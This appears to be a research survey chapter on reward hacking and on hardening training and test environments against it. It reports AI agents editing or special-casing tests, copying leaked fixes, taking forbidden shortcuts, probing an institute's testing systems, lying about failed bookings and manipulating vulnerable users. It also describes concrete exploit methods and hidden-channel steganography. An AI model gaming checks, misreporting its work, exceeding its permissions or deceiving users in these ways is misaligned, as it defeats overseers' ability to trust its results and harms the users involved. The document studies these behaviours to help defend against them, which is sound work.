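Even a designer who has identified every unwanted path may leave something valuable out of the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limits on attention and space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The recommender's objective includes only the first two.

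Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below 0. Utility starts at 16 and rises to 20 as the recommender moves all four toward 5. A short trial would show only this improvement. Utility then falls to 14.1 as the recommender gives up the remaining diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement.

The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It assumes that utility increases with every attribute and that all the attributes compete for limited resources, so that more of one eventually means less of another. For any level of utility u, an agent that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually bring utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

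- **Compactness.** For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- **A low enough minimum.** At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the objective.

The result covers any continuous objective that increases with each attribute it includes, so choosing different attributes or weights doesn't help as long as the objective still leaves an attribute out.

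A smaller example shows why compactness matters. The attributes are revenue r and well-being w, with r + w ≤ 0, and the agent maximizes only r. If utility is r + w, the agent can trade well-being for revenue without limit while utility stays at 0. The states with a utility of 0 form an unbounded line, so the compactness condition fails. If utility is instead −e^(−r) − e^(−w), the condition holds, and each further unit of well-being lost lowers utility by more than the last. Utility falls from −2 when r is 0 to about −20 when r is 3 and −148 when r is 5. How far it falls depends on how low well-being can go.

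Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that this loss disappears if the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant while optimizing the others. A path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline is weaker, since it only scores actions as if the delicate variables had stayed constant. Actually holding the omitted attributes constant is difficult because there are probably many of them and the designer may not know what they are.

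## Closing exploits in an agent's environment

A designer who can't write a complete objective can still limit what an agent can read or change. But locking a coding agent's test files, for example, helps only if the agent has no other easy way to pass the tests. Researchers ran into this problem in simulated evolution and image translation well before coding agents existed.

### Digital organisms that passed the test

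Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised the people who ran them. One account comes from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to know how they cope with frequent mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, and needed three attempts:

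1. He paused the system after every mutation, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.
2. He gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterward.
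3. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked.

The first two measures relied on an organism behaving the same way in the test as it did afterward. The third used the replication rate in the normal environment, which was what Ofria wanted to control.

### An image translator that hid its notes

CycleGAN translates images from one style to another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and a second turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards maps that look real and penalizes any difference between the original photograph and the reconstructed one. These goals conflict, because a real map leaves out details that the second network needs, such as trees and roof colors. The first network can't draw them on the map, since the map would then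 look fake.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the first network included the details anyway, in a faint, fine-grained pattern. In one example, the reconstruction reproduced black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid gray. The hidden pattern was fragile. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed it.

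Compressing every map might not close the hidden channel. Chu and colleagues compressed maps from a network that had already finished training. A network trained with the compression might have learned a coarser pattern that survived it. They suggested instead adding a layer to the map where the network could store the leftover details openly. Training would then put less pressure on the network to hide them.

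### Several copies of the same answer

In another account from Lehman and colleagues, a system evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by comparing its output with target files. One candidate deleted the target files, which gave every candidate a perfect score. Today's coding agents work in much larger environments, and many of their usual training tasks have a further weakness because they are real bugs that a programmer has already fixed, so a copy of the answer exists somewhere.

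In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on several kinds of computer work at once and found them copying answers. In a bug-fixing task, an agent retrieved the fix from the project's version history, the record of all changes to its code. In CodeWorld, a training environment in which agents add features to software, an agent copied the missing code from a folder left over from an earlier build. In FeatureBench, a similar set of test tasks, an agent found the code in a parallel source folder. Package archives and caches in CodeWorld and FeatureBench held further copies.

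In one early training run, agents copied code in 12.3% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.8% of those that earned a reward, so training was reinforcing the copying.

Copies of an answer in an agent's environment are redundant encodings, like the many dataset columns that reveal an applicant's race. Suppose there are four copies, and the agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. It then has a 94% chance of finding at least one. Deleting one copy lowers this only to 88%, and deleting three still leaves 50%.

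Zhang and colleagues removed the version history that exposed fixes, leftover build files, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored them, so that an agent's edits couldn't affect its score. They don't report how often agents copied answers afterward, so it isn't clear whether they found every copy.

Some copies of the answer lie outside the agent's computer. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a search of its own test records for cheating. It had given agents internet access on a bug-fixing benchmark because they needed to install software. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's model o3 used that access to read newer versions of the code, which already contained the fix. CAISI couldn't remove the access without first providing the software some other way.

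Several models tried to edit the tests, but none succeeded because the test files were restored before grading. OpenAI's o4-mini still passed five tasks without a real fix, for example by removing a check from the program. In a separate security benchmark, agents had to show that they could exploit a particular vulnerability by causing a visible effect on a server. Several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability. The grader checked only for the effect, so any other way of causing it worked as a proxy.

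### What hardening achieved

Few researchers have measured how much it helps to close many exploits at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures this for 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Each model attempted 40 independent task instances and also chains in which later tasks depended on earlier ones. Every task had an honest solution, and a set of rules flagged exploits from a log of the agent's actions.

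Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but went through much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

Thaman then hardened the environment with four measures, first separately and then together.

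| Measure | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Randomizing file names or intermediate results | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verifying each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Restricting access to files | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protecting the grader and making it stricter | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Together, the measures lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents evidently didn't need the exploits to do well on most of these tasks.

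An agent running o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. With that file out of reach, the same agent solved the task honestly. The honest route was available and not much longer, so the agent had little reason to look for another exploit.

The table is also indirect evidence that widespread rerouting was unlikely, though some may have occurred. The four measures' separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the combination, so some exploits must have been vulnerable to more than one measure. If agents had usually switched to another exploit when one measure stopped them, each measure would have achieved little by itself, and the combination would have achieved more than the sum of the separate effects. However, the agents had no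 chance to train in the hardened environment, so they could look for another exploit only within a single attempt.

Thaman doesn't break down the remaining 0.8% by type, so we can't tell which exploits survived or whether any became more common even as the total fell. The detection rules also cover only exploits that someone had already thought of, and blocking known exploits might lead an agent to find new ones. Thaman found no missed exploits in a manual check of 50 unflagged runs, but that is a small sample.

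### Hidden, read-only and writable tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides better evidence about which exploits survive when the block is a simple lock on test files. It changes the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version has a test that requires the wrong answer, and another has two tests that require different answers to the same question. The instructions tell the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that are wrong. An agent that passes must have broken the instructions, so cheating is easy to count. On the version with conflicting tests in realistic software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks.

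The agents used four main methods. They edited the tests, wrote code that treated the tested cases specially, made the program return different answers to repeated calls, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. Only the first requires permission to change the test files. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access:

| Access to tests | Cheating | Ordinary tasks | Methods still open |
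|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent | Good performance | All four |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Good performance | All except editing tests |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Worse performance | Guessing what the tests require |

Read-only access helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing tests. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder used that method in more than 79% of their successful cheating on the conflicting tests. If they had kept to their usual methods once the tests were read-only, at most about a fifth of their cheating would have remained. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time, so the residual effect, the share of their cheating that didn't depend on editing tests, was at least 42%.

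Cheating above those levels would count as rerouting. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often agents used each method after the lock, so their results show that other methods survived, but not whether agents used them more often.

Hiding the tests blocks nearly all the cheating methods at once, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it can't see. But it also keeps an honest agent from using the tests to find errors in its code. Allowing several submissions with feedback also had mixed effects, raising success on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible.

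### When the honest route is hard

An agent has less reason to cheat when honest work earns the same reward with little extra effort, so a block that works on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls in the harder versions, up from 12 in the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for every model. It went from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

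Thaman attributes the increase to the extra honest work, because the available exploits stayed the same. But the harder versions also contain more decoys, which may also have contributed to the increase. Neither Claude model's increase is large enough to be conclusive on its own.

Exploit rates also jumped when chains reached five tasks. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks in a way the agent can't reproduce, such as with hidden data. Thaman suggests that agents are more inclined to take shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. If so, hidden checks make some exploits harder to carry out, but they also encourage agents to try exploits by making honest success less certain.

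Training experiments provide more direct evidence that models cheat when honest solutions rarely earn reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems and deliberately let them rewrite the tests. For roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the new ones. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests always passed. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A developer who checked only at step 20 would probably have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

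With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting tests.

*ImpossibleBench* seems to contradict this, because agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easier. But none of the impossible versions can be passed honestly, so the remaining difference is how hard they are to cheat on. Zhong and colleagues point out that even an agent looking for a shortcut may need to understand a complicated program first. The results are consistent if agents respond to how hard honest work is compared with cheating. Hardening then works by making exploits more difficult, and a harder task can cancel the benefit by making honest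 work more difficult too.

### When the honest route is closed

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what models do when no honest route is available. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down or request an extension, but company policy forbids taking credits from another team without approval.

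Agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Across the whole study, most of the shortcuts came after the agent had tried the official procedure and it had failed. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of all the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

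A designer can create the same situation by accident. Cutting an agent's internet connection to hide an answer may also stop it from installing software that the task requires. This closes one exploit but increases the pressure on the agent to find another.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case in which a configuration mistake had made a cybersecurity test impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Across AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, and models often tried several methods, occasionally within one attempt. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It thinks the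 details of training matter more, which would also help explain the differences between models in *Instrumental Choices*.

If some tasks will be impossible, a designer can give the agent an acceptable way to stop. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of their blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving the models an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18. Either reminding them of the policy or stating the limit in the prompt had the same effect, so this small experiment doesn't show that a reporting option works better than clear instructions.

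Zhong and colleagues found a larger effect when agents could end an impossible task by flagging it for human attention. On the conflicting tests, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. Read-only access worked better for that model.

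## Patching exploits round after round

Hardening an environment once leaves open whatever exploits the designer missed. The designer can close those as they turn up, but if the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is right, a rich domain will always have more. Two projects from 2026 kept patching for many rounds. A model in one project was still finding new loopholes late in runs of a hundred rounds, while the search in the other eventually stopped finding any.

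### A patch for every loophole

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. In each system, a language model plays someone subject to the rules, such as a traveler buying airline tickets, and earns points for certain outcomes. For the 32 historical systems, the researchers took real regulations with well-known loopholes, removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 systems are synthetic, with loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, set in places such as a magical academy so that the model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

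The model sees the rules, the scoring and any patches so far. It doesn't see how the simulation works out consequences, and nobody asks it to look for loopholes. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn.
3. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. A plan that complies gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the round.
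4. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average reward.
5. Gemini turns each successful loophole into a written patch, which the model sees from the next round on.

Part of the reward depends on rank, so the pressure on the model doesn't ease as patches reduce the points that loopholes yield. The best remaining plan still gets a good reward, even if it scores far fewer points than plans did in the first round.

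In the main experiment, the researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B for ten rounds on each system, a total of 60 plans. They compared this with three methods that had the same budget but did no training. The table gives results for the historical systems. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that match a real amendment.

| Method | Patches | Historical loopholes rediscovered | Precision |
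|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Asking 60 times at once | No | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting | Yes | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Repeatedly prompting an untrained model with the growing list of patches worked worse than prompting it 60 times with no patches. In the airline system, the untrained model concentrated on hidden-city tickets, where a traveler books a cheaper connecting flight through the city they want to reach and skips the last leg. In later rounds, it mostly proposed the same trick for particular pairs of cities. With training, the model moved on to other loopholes, such as differences in fuel surcharges between airlines.

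It is less clear how much the patches contributed to this. The untrained model could already find over half of the historical loopholes before any were patched, so most of what training found was probably available from the start. None of the four methods trains the model without patches, so the comparison can't separate rerouting from the ordinary effect of training. Training also had no advantage outside the historical systems. It found 52.0% of the synthetic loopholes, compared with 52.4% for evolutionary search, and 52.1% of the fictional ones, compared with 60.6% for asking 60 times. According to the researchers, the weaknesses in each of these systems are concentrated around one planted loophole, so there is less to gain from continuing to adapt.

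Patching one rule system doesn't remove what the model has learned about exploiting rules. At its best checkpoint, a model trained only on the historical systems found more of the loopholes in the synthetic and fictional systems than models trained on those systems did, by over 15 percentage points. The researchers also rewrote 781 of the trained models' strategies in general terms and sorted them into 167 patterns, 23 of which appeared in unrelated areas of regulation.

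### A hundred rounds

The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five historical systems.

| System | Loopholes found | Patches written | Step with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |

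The number of loopholes kept growing, and the researchers concluded that patching and exploiting don't settle into a stable state. The last two columns complicate this conclusion. In three systems the best score came within the first dozen or so steps, and later plans often scored low, so the patches seem to have removed the most profitable exploits. The pass rate, apparently the share of plans that complied with every patch, had fallen to zero in four of the five systems. The patches may have finally worked, or there may have been so many that even honest plans broke one. A zero pass rate also doesn't show that the loopholes had run out, because with six plans per round, a loophole that each plan has a 10% chance of using goes unnoticed in 53% of rounds.

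Sixty small exploits may do less harm than the one large exploit they replaced, but they may be harder to notice. The later plans looked more compliant even though they often used the same mechanism as the earlier ones.

That mechanism survived because many of the patches prohibited the visible behavior that had earned points without addressing its cause. Another language model rated the patches as enforceable and narrow, but only moderately good at closing the wider family of exploits. The researchers also multiplied the points that plans lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The first loophole then took longer to appear, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

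### Sixty-four ways to delay a generic drug

The drug-patent system is based on the Hatch-Waxman Act, the US law that governs how generic drugs reach the market. When a brand-name company sues a generic manufacturer for patent infringement, the law can delay approval of the generic for up to 30 months.

The first patch in the simulation stopped companies from collecting several of these delays against the same generic, a change Congress made in 2003. The next patches limited how long a legal settlement could keep a generic off the market and how much the brand-name company could pay its competitor to agree. The Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches capped the total protection a company could get from reformulated versions of a drug, limited the number of lawsuits per drug, and restricted "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a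 slightly different product before the generic arrives. In the real world, members of Congress had proposed similar measures, but Congress had not passed them as of 2026.

All of these maneuvers are profitable because a few more months without competition can be worth far more than the legal work needed to get them. Most of the patches restricted one maneuver and left this incentive in place. By the end of the run, the model had found 64 loopholes and Gemini had written 58 patches.

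The first patches appeared in the same order as the real reforms, but this is weak evidence that Qwen derived them independently. Its training data almost certainly included discussions of the 2003 and 2013 changes, and probably of the later proposals too.

*Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, by Durvasula and Ouellette, describes four decades in which brand-name companies sharply increased the number of patents on each drug and generic companies kept challenging them. The average time a drug spent without generic competition hardly changed, so here too the number of maneuvers is a poor guide to the size of their effect.

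### A language model as legislature and judge

Gemini simulated the consequences of each plan, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched a real amendment. A group of experienced lawyers might have written broader patches and closed all the loopholes sooner. Real institutions also respond in ways that a fixed simulation omits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* therefore presents its results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world damage.

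The judging was only moderately reliable. People with legal backgrounds checked 100 pairs of strategies and amendments, two people to a pair. They agreed with each other on 83 pairs, and Gemini agreed with them on 78.3% of those. Gemini reported 36 matches among the 83, and the people rejected 12 of them. In one case, the amendment banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the strategy was to remove such boxes, so Gemini had counted obeying the rule as exploiting its absence. The researchers argue that strategies like this usually appear after the model has already exploited the loophole, so they don't inflate the share of loopholes rediscovered. Counting these strategies as matches would still inflate the precision of 90.85%.

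Broad plans can also score well too easily. One plan in the airline system recommended hidden-city tickets, carry-on luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate, and the researchers counted it as matching nine of the ten real amendments.

### Searching until nothing turns up

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a case where patching did reach a stopping point. About two-thirds of the models' reinforcement learning tasks involved coding, and in early experiments agents often copied a published fix, as o3 did in CAISI's tests.

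Xiaomi first removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that might reveal a solution. It also deleted all version history after each task's starting point and cut off access to outside networks. Then it gave a separate "hack agent" examples of known exploits and told it to look for more. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and kept rerunning the agent, fixing the further weaknesses it exposed, until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of the environments.

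Xiaomi warned that a model might still discover new shortcuts as it trained, so it kept auditing the model's work. A grader also set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run, but each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be 250 hacks per step. The grader's penalties and some earlier training on corrected examples of hacking probably also helped keep the rate low, so it doesn't measure the effect of the cleanup alone.

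Models could also earn reward without leaked answers and without doing the work properly. Xiaomi found that models trained without the grader increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed validation checks or changed settings specifically for the tests. Cleaning up files would not stop these workarounds. Models trained with the grader, which also ranked the quality of successful solutions, tended to make smaller and more precise changes.

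### When patching can finish

The two projects differ most clearly in how a fix changes the set of remaining exploits. A coding environment contains a limited number of files, and deleting a leaked answer doesn't create another one. Cutting off the network closes a whole class of routes, including ones nobody has listed. If every fix removes at least one exploit and adds none, a finite set must eventually run out.

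Each patch to a written rule adds new terms and limits that a plan can exploit. If a patch limits a company to five lawsuits per drug, the company can file exactly five, or split one drug into two products and file ten. In the historical systems, about half of the exploit labels for the trained models' strategies were for getting around a threshold. The share was similar for repeated prompting but only 35% for the method without patches, which is consistent with patches steering the search toward thresholds.

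As in chess, an exact definition of success can prevent this even in a complicated environment. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, an agent has to trigger a particular bug, but large programs can crash in dozens of other ways. The grader accepts a crash only if its type and location match the original bug report, which rules out unrelated crashes without anyone having to list them. Regulators can rarely define a rule's purpose this precisely.

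The projects also differ in whether honest solutions can earn reward. A correct repair earns reward in Xiaomi's coding tasks, while SocioHack rewards plans for scoring higher than other plans, even if no honest plan scores well.

Finally, exploits may remain even when a search finds none, because a different searcher or more effort might uncover them. Xiaomi guided its hack agent with examples, which is closer to the repeated prompting in SocioHack than to the training there. In SocioHack, training found 61.25% of the historical loopholes, while repeated prompting found 42.81%. A searcher trained to break Xiaomi's environments might therefore have kept finding exploits after the hack agent had stopped.

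The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a flaw in software that all the environments share has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up in any one attempt. A search with 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it. A training step with 25,000 attempts has about a 92% chance, and if the exploit earns reward, training then makes it more common. The hack agent was looking for exploits deliberately, so its chance per attempt would be higher than the model's, but it would need to be about 250 times higher for the search to match the training step.

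### Filtering out manipulative answers

Withholding reward from bad attempts, as Xiaomi's grader did, also blocks a channel, and an earlier experiment shows how a model can get around this kind of block. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. After each round, they trained the model toward the top sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth.

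In one task, a user asks the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and gives poor ratings to a chatbot that admits it. With ordinary training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but rerouted it to a subtler tactic. It talked users out of booking more often than it had without the filter, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

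The filter should have had an easy job. It could see the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
- a longer set of written principles
- a five-point scale of harm, removing anything that scored above 2
- the general instruction again, with the rejected conversations used as negative examples.

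The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly the best across tasks. Using the five-point scale together with negative examples didn't give the benefits of both. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The filter failed differently in conversations about therapy and politics. It removed most of the clearly harmful examples there, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Training favored the conversations that users rated highest, and among those that passed the filter, the highest-rated were probably often the borderline ones.

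When only 2% of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately. This behavior would have been hard to detect with random checks.

These were small models with simulated users, and much better judges are available now. But SocioHack shows a similar weakness in a newer model. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was reliable when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, but much less so when the plan relied on ambiguous procedures. Xiaomi's grader had better evidence because it could run the code, compare 16 attempts at the same task, and check whether a solution came from a leaked file. No comparable check can establish whether a chatbot mentioned the weather to help the user or to avoid a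 bad rating.

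## Testing whether a block holds

In the booking experiment, a test that counted only lies about failed bookings would have given the filter a perfect score, even though the chatbot had started talking users out of booking. To catch failures like this, a designer has to measure the whole unwanted effect, test possible proxies together, let an optimizer search again with the block in place, and state how much uncertainty remains.

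### Counting the whole effect

Suppose a coding agent uses exploit A in 6% of its attempts and exploit B in 1%, never both in the same attempt. The designer blocks A, retrains the agent and measures again.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 6% | 0% | −6 points |
| Exploit B | 1% | 4% | +3 points |
| Total | 7% | 4% | −3 points |

The blocked exploit is gone, but total exploits fell by only 43%. Of the 4 points that remain, 1 matches how often the agent used B before the block, and the other 3 are rerouting.

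This split assumes that B would have stayed at 1% without the block. Retraining alone might have raised it, so a better comparison is an agent retrained for just as long without the block. If that agent used B in 3% of attempts, only 1 point of the rise would be due to rerouting. The designer also needs enough attempts. With 100 attempts before the block and 100 after, B would turn up about once and then about four times, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, a rise of 3 points is more than four times its standard error.

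Adding up the rates for each type of exploit counts an attempt more than once if it involves several types. Thaman's benchmark records every type of exploit in an attempt but counts the attempt once in the total. The measured rate also depends on how a task is defined. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that agents could cheat on 15% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular coding benchmark. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 53%, although both papers give the same total of 3,632 successful hacks across five benchmarks. The lower figure probably leaves out tasks that also appear in another benchmark. A designer who changed definitions between the two measurements could mistake a difference like this for the effect of a block.

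A list of known exploits will miss new ones, so the designer also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the list. One option is to compare the score an agent receives with a score recomputed on hidden data. In Thaman's benchmark, an agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file with invented results. The submission passed every automated check, and only the recomputation exposed it. But recomputation can't detect a copied answer, because the answer is correct, so the designer still needs the logs.

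A block is no use if it stops exploits but also rejects honest work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) recommends running each repaired test on a known correct solution and treating an error or a skipped check as a failure. It also recommends running the test on the exploit itself instead of relying on a language model's judgment that the test would block it.

### Changing several proxies together

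Suppose a core feature adds 1 to a classifier's score and each of two shortcuts adds 0.8, but any of them that points to the wrong label subtracts its amount instead. The classifier's answer is right when the score is positive. When all three point to the right label, the score is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers it to 1.0, so the answer doesn't change. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the answer is wrong. An auditor who reverses one shortcut at a time and looks for changed answers will conclude that neither shortcut matters.

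This is a *flip test*, which counts how often an edit changes the model's prediction. A *margin test* measures how far the edit moves the score. In this example it would detect both shortcuts, because reversing either one moves the score by 1.6.

Alavi compared the two tests on the cat and dog photographs with eight artificial shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. If a network relied on all eight equally and ignored the animal, changing one shortcut could change its prediction only when at least three already pointed to the wrong label, which happens in about 0.6% of images. In the experiment, changing a single shortcut never altered more than 1.3% of the original network's predictions.

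The flip test found none of the eight shortcuts in three of the five training runs, because the other shortcuts outweighed the one that changed. It found one shortcut in another run and all eight in the last. The margin test found all eight in every run. When Alavi retrained the networks to ignore the shortcuts each test had found, accuracy on the worst group averaged 14.1% with the flip test and 71.2% with the margin test.

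A margin test is so sensitive that almost any large edit moves the score a little, even one that leaves the shortcut unchanged, so the test needs a fair comparison. In experiments with birds and cars, Alavi first compared each edit with slight changes in brightness and blur. With that comparison, 9 of 28 checks on shortcuts that retraining had already covered still raised an alarm. None did when the comparison also included a placebo, such as replacing one water background with another. Alavi chose the placebo after seeing the earlier results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test would have given.

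A margin test can show that a proxy matters, but not what happens when several change at once. Eight shortcuts have 256 combinations, and twenty have over a million. In the experiment with four shortcuts, Alavi predicted the effect of each combination by adding the score changes that single edits caused on each image. The predicted accuracies were off by 1 percentage point on average but by as much as 16. An auditor could use such sums to pick the most damaging combinations and then test those directly.

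The same approach works for a lending model if the auditor can see the credit score behind each yes-or-no decision. The auditor can test whether the remaining inputs jointly reveal race by training a classifier to predict race from all of them, as researchers do with erased representations.

Exploits can hide one another too. One task in the audit by Zhong and colleagues asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed without doing so in three ways:

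- They installed empty packages with the right names.
- They ran a dummy process that looked like the display program.
- They replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer.

A designer who closed only one of these routes at a time could see the agent still pass each time and wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

### Searching again with the block in place

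The designer has to train or search again with the block in place to measure rerouting, because a frozen model shows only the residual effect.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows how much a test result can change when the attacker knows about the defense. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a language model reads, and its list of pieces can reveal which data its developers used to build it. Removing selected pieces lowered the AUC of an existing attack to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing. When the attacker knew about the defense and switched to other features, two attacks reached AUCs of 0.653 and 0.694. The higher of these is about four times as far above 0.5 as the existing attack's AUC.

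Zhong and colleagues automated this kind of search for coding tasks. A "hacker" model tries to pass a task's checks without doing the task, and a "fixer" model patches the checks whenever the hacker succeeds. A solver then confirms that honest work still passes. The process repeats until the hacker fails three times in one round or ten rounds have passed. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the hacker could read the checks. The researchers then attacked the patched checks with stronger models that could not read them.

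| Benchmark | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about known exploits | 50% | 39% |

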